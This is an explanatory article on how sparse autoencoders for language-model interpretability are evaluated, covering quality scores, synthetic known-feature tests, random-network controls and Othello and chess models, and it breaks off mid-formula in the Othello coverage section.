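# Testing sparse autoencoders against known answers and random networks

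## What a sparse autoencoder claims to find, and why the claim needs a control

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts a person can understand. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies the computation inside a network as well as its output. It grew out of work in the 1990s, when neuroscientists decomposed natural images into sparse combinations of basic patterns and found a surprising match with the activity of cells in the visual cortex (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). Researchers have since trained SAEs on models as large as GPT-4 and published ready-made ones for the open models Gemma and Llama.

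Nobody has a list of the concepts that a language model uses, so researchers can't check an SAE's output directly and instead judge it by indirect quality scores. They can test whether those scores track what they are meant to measure by applying SAEs in cases where the right answer is already known and in cases where there is little or nothing to find.

### Activations, features and superposition

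Current language models are mostly transformers, networks that pass text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), through a stack of layers. For each token the network carries a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, from layer to layer. Each layer $\ell$ adds two contributions to it. An attention module brings in information from other tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms what is already there:

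$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell$$

Interpretability researchers call this running sum the residual stream and often train SAEs on it. Its vector at one layer for one token is called an activation.

SAEs rest on the assumption that each feature has its own direction in the space of activations. A feature is a property that the network itself represents, such as "this text is in French". In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) write an activation as a sum, $a_1 f_1 + a_2 f_2 + \dots$, where $f_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $a_i$ is how strongly it is present. Only this representation has to be linear, and the network can use any amount of nonlinear computation to work out that a text is in French. The best-known evidence is arithmetic on word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives "queen". Barez and colleagues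 add that linear classifiers can detect many properties from activations, and that adding a single direction can change a model's behaviour. They also list counterexamples, such as features spread over several interacting subspaces, and treat the assumption as an approximation that holds in some settings.

The word "feature" is hard to define. Elhage and colleagues considered calling any function of the input a feature, but that would include mixtures such as "cat plus car". Restricting the word to properties humans understand would exclude anything a protein-folding network might discover that chemists have not. They loosely defined a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and admitted that this definition is slightly circular.

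A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$. Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks can exploit this. They trained networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were dense (often active), the network represented the two most important ones in a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. It causes interference, since one active feature makes its neighbours look faintly active too, but this does little harm when features are rarely active together.

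Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. It would explain why single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and it would mean that researchers need a list of directions longer than the number of dimensions. An SAE is a way to learn such a list. Barez and colleagues note that neurons can respond to unrelated things for other reasons, and that methods like the SAE can return interpretable directions even when there is no superposition.

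### How the autoencoder works

The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a longer vector $z$, most of whose entries are zero. The decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the activation:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D z + b_D$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of $z$ is a latent, and each column of $W_D$ is the direction that the decoder adds in when that latent is active. The columns together form the dictionary. The number of latents divided by the number of dimensions in $x$ is the expansion factor. Training adjusts the weights to minimise, on average over many activations,

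$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the latents' values, weighted by $\lambda$, and it pushes the SAE to use few latents at a time. The sum is a substitute for the number of non-zero latents, which researchers want to keep low but can't minimize directly by gradient descent, because a small change in the weights usually leaves that number unchanged. The SAE could lower the sum without using fewer latents by shrinking every value in $z$ and lengthening the columns of $W_D$ to compensate, so researchers usually hold the columns at length 1.

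Even so, the penalty presses down a latent's value when the feature is plainly there. Several of the common variants avoid this, and others change what the dictionary has to do:

- ReLU SAEs use the equations above.
- TopK SAEs, which *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) tests at scale, drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest latents for each activation.
- BatchTopK SAEs, introduced in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), apply that budget to a whole batch, so a complex input can use more than $k$ latents and a simple one fewer.
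- JumpReLU SAEs, the proposal of Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, give each latent a learned threshold, with zero below it and the unchanged value above it.
- Matryoshka SAEs, described in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), train nested dictionaries of growing size, each of which must rebuild the activation alone.

Someone who reads a trained SAE as a map of the network claims that the network uses the directions in the dictionary, and that each latent is active if and only if the matching feature is present. Both claims are inferences, because the training loss rewards only accurate reconstruction from few latents.

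### The usual quality scores

Two scores come almost straight from the loss. Explained variance compares the reconstruction error with the total spread of the activations around their mean $\bar{x}$:

$$1 - \frac{\sum \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

An SAE's reconstruction score is 1 if it rebuilds every activation exactly, and 0 if it does no better than returning the mean activation every time. L0 is the average number of latents active on one input. An SAE can reconstruct activations better by using more active latents, so each number is hard to interpret without the other.

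A reconstruction can be close in distance and still lose something the language model needs. To test for this, researchers put $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$ while the model is running and let it finish the computation. Let $H_{\text{orig}}$ be the model's normal loss in predicting the next token, $H^*$ its loss with the reconstruction in place, and $H_0$ its loss with zeros in place. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark for SAEs, define loss recovered as

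$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

The score is 1 when the swap does not raise the loss and 0 when the reconstruction is no better than zeros. The score can make a reconstruction look better than it is, because zeroing a layer's activations may damage a model badly. If the normal loss were 3 and zeroing raised it to 11, a reconstruction that raised it to 3.4 would still score 0.95.

The auto-interpretability score measures how well a written description of a latent predicts when the latent is active. In SAEBench, a language model reads texts that activate the latent, with the activating tokens marked, and writes a short description. A language-model judge then receives the description and fourteen unmarked texts in shuffled order: two on which the latent is most active, two sampled in proportion to its activity, and ten drawn at random from the rest. The judge predicts which texts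 activate the latent, and the score is its accuracy. If none of the random texts activated the latent, a judge that always answered "no" would be right on ten of the fourteen, or 71%, so the raw score is hard to interpret without a baseline.

This task is called detection. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) supplies the standard prompt for a companion task, fuzzing. The judge sees texts with certain tokens marked and decides whether those tokens fit the description. For a latent described as football positions, specifically the tight end, a correct example marks "tight end" in a sentence about the player Rob Gronkowski, while an incorrect one marks "about" and "men" in a sentence about coaches. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) treats fuzzing as the stricter task because the description has to fit the place where the latent is active, not just the surrounding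 text. Some papers, such as *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), report both tasks as an AUC, which is the probability that the judge ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5.

Sparse probing starts with a labelled concept, such as positive sentiment in product reviews, and finds the $k$ latents whose average value differs most between texts with and without it. It then trains a linear classifier to recognise the concept from those $k$ latents alone. High accuracy at $k=1$ suggests that a single latent stands for the concept. SAEBench runs 35 such tasks, on concepts including professions and programming languages. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* uses an earlier form of the test, which tries every latent on each of 61 tasks and records the best result. This gives a larger dictionary more chances to match a concept by luck.

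RAVEL, the causal editing score, measures whether editing an SAE's latents can change one fact in the model's output without changing others. The SAE encodes the model's activations for the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo", and a trained mask selects which latent values to copy from Tokyo into Paris. The decoder turns the edited latents back into an activation, which the model uses to complete prompts. If the edit is clean, the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The score averages success at making the intended change with success at leaving other facts alone. Karvonen and colleagues also trained a more flexible intervention as a ceiling for this task, and it scored 0.87.

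SAEBench combines eight metrics, which don't include explained variance. Four are loss recovered (plotted against L0), auto-interpretability in its detection form, sparse probing and RAVEL. A fifth measures feature absorption, in which a general latent doesn't activate where a more specific one activates in its place. A sixth, unlearning, tests the removal of dangerous biology knowledge. The last two test whether deleting a few latents removes one concept and leaves the others intact.

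### Why all of these are proxies

An SAE can achieve perfect reconstruction and sparsity even if its latents mean nothing. Karvonen and colleagues give the limiting case of an SAE with unlimited latents and an L0 of 1, which could act as a lookup table by assigning a separate latent to each activation and reconstructing it exactly. Ordinary SAEs have a milder version of this problem. Every pig is a mammal, so an SAE with a "pig" latent and a "mammal" latent needs both for a text about pigs. If it learns "mammal except pig" in place of "mammal", it needs only one, which improves the loss but makes the dictionary worse.

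The other scores use outside information, from a language-model judge or from human labels, but that information is incomplete. People have labeled only a tiny part of what a language model represents. Descriptions can fit a latent's strongest examples and miss its failures. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) reports that latents in TopK SAEs that look interpretable on top examples can stop activating when someone paraphrases the text.

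The scores also disagree with one another. In the SAEBench comparison, Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct somewhat worse than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs at the same L0, yet do best on absorption, sparse probing and RAVEL in the usual range of L0. ReLU SAEs come last on loss recovered, and at high L0 they come first on sparse probing with one latent. Which of these SAEs is closest to the model's real features? Nothing in the table can settle that. Agreement between scores would not settle it either. In results reported in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a hundredfold increase in training data moved one SAE's auto-interpretability score from 0.659 to 0.683 and its RAVEL score from 0.499 to 0.500. Perhaps the SAE had found nearly everything it was going to find on 1% of the data, or perhaps the scores barely register what the rest of the data changed. (Whether the SAEBench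 scores are even steady enough to rank SAEs is the question of *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026).)

### Known answers and null models

A high score is evidence of real features only to the extent that it is more likely when the features are real than when they are not. Bayes' rule puts this in terms of odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{real} \mid \text{high})}{P(\text{not real} \mid \text{high})} = \frac{P(\text{high} \mid \text{real})}{P(\text{high} \mid \text{not real})} \times \frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{not real})}$$

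We can't estimate the middle fraction from a language model alone, because nobody knows which of its latents are real. SAE researchers have built both kinds of control that laboratory scientists use for the same problem. A positive control is a sample known to contain the substance being tested for, and a negative control is a sample known to lack it.

A positive control requires ground truth. Researchers can invent a set of features and generate activations from them, or use a network whose task involves facts they can compute, such as one that plays Othello or chess. They can then test whether the SAE finds the features and, separately, whether the quality score is higher for SAEs that find more of them.

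If an SAE fails to recover known features from data that the researcher generated from sparse features with fixed directions, the failure counts heavily against the method. The data has the structure that SAEs assume, and a language model is unlikely to be easier. A defender can still object that the invented features were too correlated or too rare to resemble real ones, and that objection needs an answer in each case. If some SAEs recover the features well and others badly but all receive the same score, the score is a poor measure of recovery. Success shows only that the method works under the conditions the researcher built in, which language models may not meet.

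A negative control needs a null model, a case in which the thing the method claims to find is absent by construction. If the claim is that SAE latents reveal what a network learned, a network with random weights can serve as the null model because it has learned nothing. A score meant to support that claim must be lower on the random network. If it stays high, it is not evidence of learned features in the trained network, although the trained network's latents may still be real. A random network's activations can still have structure, because the input text is structured and some of that structure survives passing through the network.

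### The saliency-map precedent

The random-weights test entered interpretability through image classifiers. A saliency map is meant to highlight the pixels that mattered to a network's decision. By 2018 researchers had many ways to draw one, and they often judged a method by whether its maps looked sensible. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and redrew the maps at each step. If a map reflects what the network learned, it should change substantially when the weights are randomized.

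Maps made from the plain gradient (how much the output changes when a pixel changes) and from GradCAM changed when the team randomised the network's weights. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM did not, however much of the network was random. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the team randomised several blocks of weights, although the pattern of positive and negative pixels lost its correlation with the original almost at once. In another test the team shuffled the training labels, so that a network could only memorise them, and compared its maps with those of a properly trained network. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the image for the network trained on shuffled labels.

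Adebayo and colleagues explained the result by comparing some saliency maps to the strikingly similar output of an edge detector, a classical image filter that uses no model or training. They analyzed a network with one convolutional layer of 3×3 filters, where the gradient at a pixel depends only on which units near that pixel are active. The pattern of active units is the same across a uniform patch and changes at an edge, so the map accurately shows the image's edges whatever the weights are, without giving any information about the network.

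They noted that a map that ignores the weights is useless for debugging a model but may still carry information about the architecture, since even untrained networks process images in non-trivial ways. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later showed that the outcome of the random-weights test also depends on the images. Guided Backpropagation passed on specially composed pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. A failed null test therefore rules out a method only for the use and data tested, and a broader conclusion requires varying both.

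### The dead salmon

The recent statistical version of the argument is named after a 2009 neuroscience demonstration in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that predicted the emotions in the photographs. The analysis tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance. Searching 65,000 latents for one that matches a concept can also produce a match by chance.

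Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, collect cases in which interpretability methods give plausible explanations of random networks. Saliency maps are on the list, and so are SAEs, on the strength of the work now titled *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). Their immediate remedy is a hypothesis test. Apply the method to the trained network and record how well it does, $T_{\text{obs}}$. Apply the same method to $B$ randomised versions of the network and record $T^{(1)}, \dots, T^{(B)}$. Then

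$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T^{(b)} \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is below the conventional 0.05 threshold. For the null, researchers can fully randomise the network, reset a single block, rotate the activations at random, or use a half-trained checkpoint, and each choice tests a different hypothesis.

Méloux and colleagues applied the test to linear probes, which are classifiers trained with labels to read a property from activations. On BERT, an older language model, probes for the sentiment of film reviews did much better than guessing at every layer, but at no layer did they do significantly better than probes on 100 randomised BERTs. Probes for parts of speech beat the randomised networks only in the middle layers. The other layers do contain that information, but much of it is already in the token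 embeddings, the vectors the network starts with, and remains after passing through random layers. The result was more favourable in a third experiment, which probed Pythia-160M, a small open language model, for the latitude and longitude of place names. This time the team randomised everything except the embeddings. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation, random layers reduced this to about 38%, and the trained network's final layers explained clearly more than the random ones. Training's contribution is the difference between the trained and randomised networks, which can be much smaller than the difference between the trained network and guessing.

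Yet they call correcting such artefacts "a very low bar". They are more concerned with identifiability, which is whether the evidence singles out one explanation. They give the example of a toy network in which two internal nodes, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. The network still works if either node is deleted, so A alone explains its behaviour as well as B alone does. Comparing the network with a random one would not help to choose between these explanations. SAEs face the same difficulty on a larger scale. They are based on the assumption that hidden concepts generated the activations, and in general nobody can recover hidden causes from their effects without further information. In a synthetic test, the researcher has that information because they chose the causes.

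## The first synthetic tests and the first random network, 2022 to 2023

The networks in which Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in 2022 were small enough to write on one line. The input $x$ is a list of feature strengths, most of them zero and the others random numbers between 0 and 1. A matrix $W$ squeezes the list into a shorter vector $h$, and the network then tries to get the list back:

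$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction of feature $i$. The bias $b$ and the ReLU remove interference between features. In the pentagon arrangement, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. When one feature is active at strength 1, its two neighbours have outputs of cos 72° = 0.31 before the bias and ReLU are applied, and the two features on the far side have outputs of −0.81. The ReLU sets the negative outputs to zero, and a bias of about −0.31 cancels the positive interference. This requires sparse features, because the interference from several active at once adds up. Without the ReLU, the network keeps one feature per dimension and drops the rest, however sparse they are.

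A researcher studying a language model sees only $h$, but in the toy network the researcher also knows $W$ and $x$. Elhage and colleagues remarked that this is what makes toy models possible to study. They saw three ways to deal with superposition: train models without it, find the feature directions in an ordinary model afterwards, or combine the two. They described the second as a standard dictionary learning problem, in which one looks for a list of directions such that every activation is a sum of a few of them. A method for this could be tried first on activations whose true directions were already known.

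### The Conjecture recipe

The first prominent trial of this kind with an SAE was Conjecture's *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an interim report that Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge published in December 2022 while working at Conjecture, an AI company. They generated artificial activations in four steps:

1. Draw 512 directions at random in a space of 256 dimensions. These are the true features.
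2. Give each feature a probability of being active. The team took these from a normal distribution with random correlations, so that some features tended to have high probabilities together.
3. Shrink the probabilities exponentially along the list, which makes some features much rarer than others, and rescale them so that five features are active on average.
4. For each activation, switch features on or off according to their probabilities, give each active one a strength between 0 and 1, and add up the directions multiplied by their strengths.

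The data was probably easier for the SAE than a language model's activations would be. Two random directions in 256 dimensions have a typical cosine of about 0.06. With five features active, the interference along an inactive feature's direction is typically about 0.08, while an active feature has an average strength of 0.5. The correlations between features were also loose, because once the probabilities are set, the recipe switches each feature on or off independently. Readers raised both points at the time, and the team accepted them. One reader asked why the team used random directions when a toy network could have learned them. The team answered that random directions in so many dimensions are spread out almost as well as learned ones and need no training.

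The team used a ReLU SAE, which had 512 latents in the basic experiment, one for each true feature. They used the usual loss, but divided the reconstruction error by the number of dimensions and the sparsity penalty by the number of latents. They called the penalty's weight $\alpha$. Nothing in this loss includes the true directions. The team thought it quite possible that the SAE would learn other directions that reconstructed the data well, and was slightly surprised when it didn't.

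### Mean max cosine similarity

A trained SAE lists its latents in no particular order, so the team needed a way to match them with the true features. For each true direction $f_i$ they found the most similar decoder direction $d_j$, and then averaged these best matches over all $G$ true features:

$$\mathrm{MMCS} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \max_j \cos(f_i, d_j)$$

The mean max cosine similarity (MMCS) is the average, over all true features, of each feature's highest cosine similarity with any learned direction. It equals 1 when every true direction has an exact counterpart. Suppose three true features lie in a plane at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and an SAE has learned directions at 5, 120 and 200 degrees. The best matches are cos 5° = 0.996, cos 0° = 1 and cos 40° = 0.766, so the MMCS is 0.92, a high score even though the best match for one of the three features is 40 degrees off. It is more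 informative to count a feature as found only when its best match exceeds 0.9, which shows that the SAE has found two of the three. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) reports a feature recovery rate alongside the cosine similarities.

The score is also never zero by chance. An SAE with many latents gets many attempts at each true feature, and the best attempt will be somewhat close even if all the latents point in random directions. The size of this chance floor follows from a short calculation. The cosine of two random directions in $n$ dimensions is as often negative as positive, and its typical size is $1/\sqrt{n}$, the figure that *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025) also gives. Much larger values are rare: the probability that the cosine exceeds $t$ is at most $e^{-nt^2/2}$. Among $m$ random directions, then, the expected number that exceed $t$ is at most $m\,e^{-nt^2/2}$.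 This falls to 1 when

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln m}{n}}$$

so the best of the $m$ random directions will usually have a cosine no higher than roughly this. (Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, derive the full limiting distributions of such extreme angles.) For 512 latents in 256 dimensions the floor is at most about 0.22, and a dictionary eight times larger raises it only to 0.25. Cutting the number of dimensions matters far more. With 512 latents in 64 dimensions the same formula gives 0.44, and in a plane it is useless, because it gives a number above 1. There one can work out the chance score directly: three random arrows would average 0.61 against the three true directions in the example, which makes 0.92 less impressive.

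MMCS has flaws that correcting for chance doesn't fix. It measures only whether each true feature has a matching latent, so an SAE can add any number of meaningless latents, or several copies of the same one, without lowering its score. The Conjecture report acknowledged the problem with copies. MMCS also uses only the decoder, so it can't detect when a latent has the right direction but is active on the wrong inputs or at the wrong strength.

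The L1 penalty always causes some error in strength, because it pushes latent values down. For a single feature of strength $a$ and a penalty $\lambda z$ on the latent's value, the SAE minimises $(a-z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is smallest at $z = a - \lambda/2$. Even an SAE with perfect directions therefore misses activations weaker than $\lambda/2$ altogether. Sharkey later listed this among the method's unsolved problems.

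### What the synthetic test showed

The SAE recovered the true features almost completely when the penalty $\alpha$ was between about 0.03 and 0.3. With a much higher penalty, too few latents were active, and with a much lower one, too many were. In the low-penalty case, the SAE still reconstructed the data very accurately, although its directions were wrong. This was an early demonstration, on data whose true features were known, that an SAE can reconstruct its data well without finding the features, so reconstruction error alone is a poor basis for choosing the penalty.

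Dictionary size mattered less. Recovery stayed close to complete with one to eight times as many latents as true features, and declined only slowly beyond that. This was encouraging for work on language models, where nobody knows the number of true features and the natural choice is a large dictionary. The team also found that larger dictionaries needed larger penalties, which made good settings harder to find. Much of this difficulty arose because their loss divided the penalty by the number of latents, a choice Sharkey later called "pretty silly". Doubling the dictionary therefore halved the penalty on each latent.

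Since no one can compute MMCS against the true features of a language model, the team looked for substitutes that would point to the same settings. They proposed three:

- **Dead latents**, which never activate. In the synthetic data these appeared only when the dictionary or the penalty was too large. The largest values of both that produced no dead latents were 512 latents and a penalty of 0.177, inside the range where recovery was best.
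- **A plateau in the loss.** As the penalty rose, the reconstruction error stayed roughly flat for a while and then jumped, and the flat stretch coincided with good recovery.
- **Agreement between dictionaries.** The team computed MMCS between each dictionary and larger ones trained separately, reasoning that there are many ways to be wrong and only one way to be right. Agreement peaked at the correct size.

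They then trained SAEs on a six-layer language model with 31 million parameters, using the 1,024-dimensional activations inside one of its MLPs, and the substitutes stopped agreeing. There were no dead latents even in a dictionary of 102,400. The loss showed no clear peak to steer by. Agreement between dictionaries never rose above about 0.4. The chance formula puts the floor for the largest dictionary at about 0.15, so the SAEs had probably found something in common, but they were far from converging on one list. (Even that comparison flatters them a little, because MLP activations are mostly positive, and directions that all lean the same way resemble one another more than random ones do.)

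The report listed several possible causes for this failure. The SAEs might have been too small or trained too briefly. The synthetic data had only twice as many features as dimensions, and no noise. A real feature might be spread over a range of directions, leaving no single true direction to find. The team also suggested, with many qualifications, that the model might have more than 100,000 features. Sharkey later regretted giving the number, because readers made too much of it, and said he strongly suspected that the SAEs had been undertrained.

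Early in 2023, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge reported further tests in a set of slides, *Minor sparse coding update*. They made the synthetic data harder, with eight times as many features as dimensions, and used a much smaller language model, with a residual stream only 16 numbers wide. The plots for the two now looked much more alike. The slides also list 31 randomly sampled latents, with a guess at what each responds to. One is active on commas after numbers, another on Greek letters, and another on the 9 in dates such as 19xx. The notes mark six as responding, or possibly responding, to several unrelated things. Most of the clear cases respond to particular tokens or small groups of tokens. The team left a comparison with random directions for later. By June, other researchers had replicated the synthetic result, including Trenton Bricken at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

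### Shuffling the weights of a one-layer transformer

A reader commenting on the December report had asked for the opposite test, training an SAE on data that plainly has no large set of features, such as random points in a square, to see whether it learns some anyway. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) ran a similar control on a language model. They trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from a one-layer transformer whose MLP has 512 neurons, and mostly analyzed a dictionary of 4,096 latents.

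For the control, the team shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in the trained transformer. The shuffled network has the same individual weights, so any difference between the two networks must come from how training arranged them. The team then trained an SAE on the shuffled network's activations. Many of its latents responded to one token each, such as "span", "file" or a full stop. Others responded to seemingly arbitrary pieces of a recognisable kind of text, such as computer code, and the team could not find an interpretation of these that made much sense. They concluded that training gives activations a richer structure than the text alone supplies.

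They also scored both sets of latents in three ways, and here the result is less tidy than later accounts suggest.

The first score came from a human judge, one of the paper's authors, who rated SAE latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The score, out of 14, measures how well an interpretation fits both the activating text and the latent's effect on the model's output. On the trained network, the median was 12 for SAE latents and 0 for individual neurons. Latents from the shuffled network scored lower than those from the trained one, splitting into a group at zero and a group with middling scores. Part of that gap was inevitable, because in a shuffled network a latent's effect on the output has nothing to do with the text that activates it. The latent therefore cannot earn the points for output and can score at most 11.

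For the automated score, Claude read 49 examples for each latent, wrote a description, and used the description to predict the latent's activation on about 540 tokens it had not seen. The score was the rank correlation between the predicted and actual values. The shuffled network's latents had the higher median score.

The same appendix explains this result. The team called a latent "single token" if the same token produced the strongest activation in all 20 of its top examples. The shuffled network had more of these latents, and they were purer, with even their weak activations occurring on that one token. Such a latent is trivial to describe and to predict. Among the remaining latents, those from the trained network scored higher, while those from the shuffled network did about as well as ordinary neurons. A median over all latents mixes the two groups. If 60% of the shuffled network's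 latents are single-token and score 0.9, while most of the trained network's latents are more complex and score 0.5, the shuffled network has a much higher median even if its other latents are gibberish.

The last score was based on the network's output, since each latent makes some next tokens more likely and others less likely. Claude received the description it had written earlier, along with 100 tokens, half of them promoted by the latent and half random, and judged which ones could plausibly follow. Guessing gives 0.5. The medians were 0.74 for the trained network's latents, 0.53 for its neurons and 0.50 for the shuffled network's latents. Bricken and colleagues pointed out that the last figure was almost inevitable, given random output weights. The 0.74 is more informative because an SAE is trained only on activations, not on what the network does with them afterwards. A match between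 what activates a latent and what the latent promotes is therefore evidence that the network uses that direction.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, which reports a closer match between random and trained networks in larger models, describes the 2023 auto-interpretability scores as effective at distinguishing the two. This is true of the output-based score and for latents that respond to more than one token. But the activation-based score as a whole, which is more similar to the scores SAE researchers use today, was higher for the random network.

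The team's best evidence came from individual latents whose meaning they could check by computer. One responds to Arabic script, which is easy to recognise from character codes. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. Deleting the latent makes the model worse at predicting Arabic text. An SAE trained on a second transformer, with different random starting weights, produced a latent whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with the first one's. This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because both transformers were trained on the same kind of text and Arabic script is conspicuous in any text. The deletion result doesn't have that problem. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged picking these examples because they were easy to analyse.

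### The state of the evidence at the end of 2023

The synthetic result was solid, and several groups had reproduced it. If activations are sums of a few fixed directions, a simple SAE with a sensibly set penalty can find those directions without being told how many there are. Bricken and colleagues said that toy models with known features had been crucial to their early progress. It was unclear how far the result would hold with many more features, stronger correlations and rarer events until larger tests such as *SynthSAEBench* (2026).

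There was also good reason to think that some SAE latents in a small trained transformer correspond to things the transformer uses. The evidence came from deleting latents and measuring effects on the output, tests that would give no meaningful result in a random network.

The case was weaker for the claim that high auto-interpretability scores indicate learned features. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues concluded in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2024, first released in September 2023) that a scalable method could resolve superposition in language models. Part of their evidence was that SAE latents had higher auto-interpretability scores than neurons and the output of other decomposition methods. They also traced the effect of particular latents on the model's behaviour, which is a separate and better argument. But latents from the shuffled one-layer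 transformer had outscored latents from the trained one, which had outscored the trained transformer's neurons. A method can therefore score higher than neurons even when the network contains no learned features.

A careful reader of the appendix could have drawn that conclusion in October 2023. Bricken and colleagues trusted no metric more than human judgement, and wrote that researchers were to some extent "wandering in the dark" about whether they were extracting good features. But they named automated interpretability as a strong contender for solving the problem.

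## Othello and chess models as tests with known answers, 2023 to 2024

In the synthetic tests, researchers knew every feature, but no network had learned them. A model trained on a board game learns its own way of representing the game, yet a short program can replay the moves and work out what is on every square. If the model represents the board, which isn't obvious because its input never includes the board, an SAE trained on its activations should have latents for facts such as "there is a knight on f3".

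### How a model that reads only moves comes to track the board

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 grid. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and one the player already has. The trapped discs then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on discs that may have changed colour several times since they were placed. Othello has far too many possible games to memorise, so training a model to predict legal moves strongly favours tracking the state of the board.

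Kenneth Li and colleagues trained the model now known as OthelloGPT. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, describe it as a transformer with 8 layers and a residual stream of 512 numbers, trained from scratch on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each token names the square where a player puts a disc. The model learned the rules well enough that when Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) sampled 1,000 games from it for *From States to Dynamics*, 885 contained no illegal move.

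Li's team showed that a nonlinear probe, a small network trained with labels, could read the board from the activations. That left open how much of the work the probe itself was doing. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found that a linear probe is enough if the labels are right. For each square $s$, the probe turns an activation $h$ into three probabilities:

$$p_s = \mathrm{softmax}(W_s h)$$

The three rows of $W_s$ are directions for "empty", "mine" and "theirs", where "mine" refers to the player about to move. Probes that use the absolute labels "black" and "white" instead of these relative ones do much worse. On a smaller model that plays on a 6×6 board, *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Zhang, 2026) measured 98.0% accuracy with relative labels and 75.5% with absolute ones. Relative labels suit the task because the same rule for finding legal moves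 then works for both players.

A probe can detect information that the model never uses. In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin (2024) tested whether the model used the board information by changing activations along the probe directions, so that the represented board differed from the real one. The model then predicted moves that were legal on the edited board, with almost no errors.

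Adam Karvonen trained a chess model with the same architecture on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. Its input is ordinary chess notation, such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3". It predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time, and linear probes can again read the board in terms of "mine" and "yours".

These results make the board a reasonable answer key, though a safer one for OthelloGPT than for the chess model. Cao and colleagues report that Keyon Vafa and colleagues found an inconsistency in a version of OthelloGPT trained on championship games: after one opening, it predicts a move that it rejects after another opening leading to the same board. Vafa's team found no such failure in the version trained on random games, which is the one used in most SAE tests. The chess model, like the championship version, was trained on human games.

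### Coverage and board reconstruction

Karvonen and colleagues call each yes-or-no fact about a position a board state property. For chess they used 768 properties for the board's contents, one for each combination of 64 squares and 12 kinds of piece, plus a list of strategic properties, such as whether the player can capture the opponent's queen. For Othello they used 128, one for each combination of 64 squares and two owners. For each game they trained more than 500 SAEs, each with 4,096 or 8,192 latents, on activations after the sixth layer. They took readings only right before White moved, so that "mine" always meant White.

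A latent has a strength, while a property is simply true or false. To compare them, the team counted latent $i$ as "on" if its value exceeds a fraction $t$ of the highest value it reaches anywhere in the data:

$$\phi_{i,t}(x) = 1 \ \text{ if } \ z_i(x) > t \cdot z_i^{\max}, \ \text{ otherwise } 0$$

They tried $t = 0, 0.1, \dots, 0.9$, and the best value was usually 0.2 or lower. An "on" latent can then serve as a classifier for a property $g$. Its precision is the share of its "on" positions where the property holds, and its recall is the share of the property's positions where it is on. The F1 score combines the two. With $TP$ true positives, $FP$ false positives and $FN$ false negatives,

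$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Coverage takes the best single latent for each property in the set $G$ and averages their scores:

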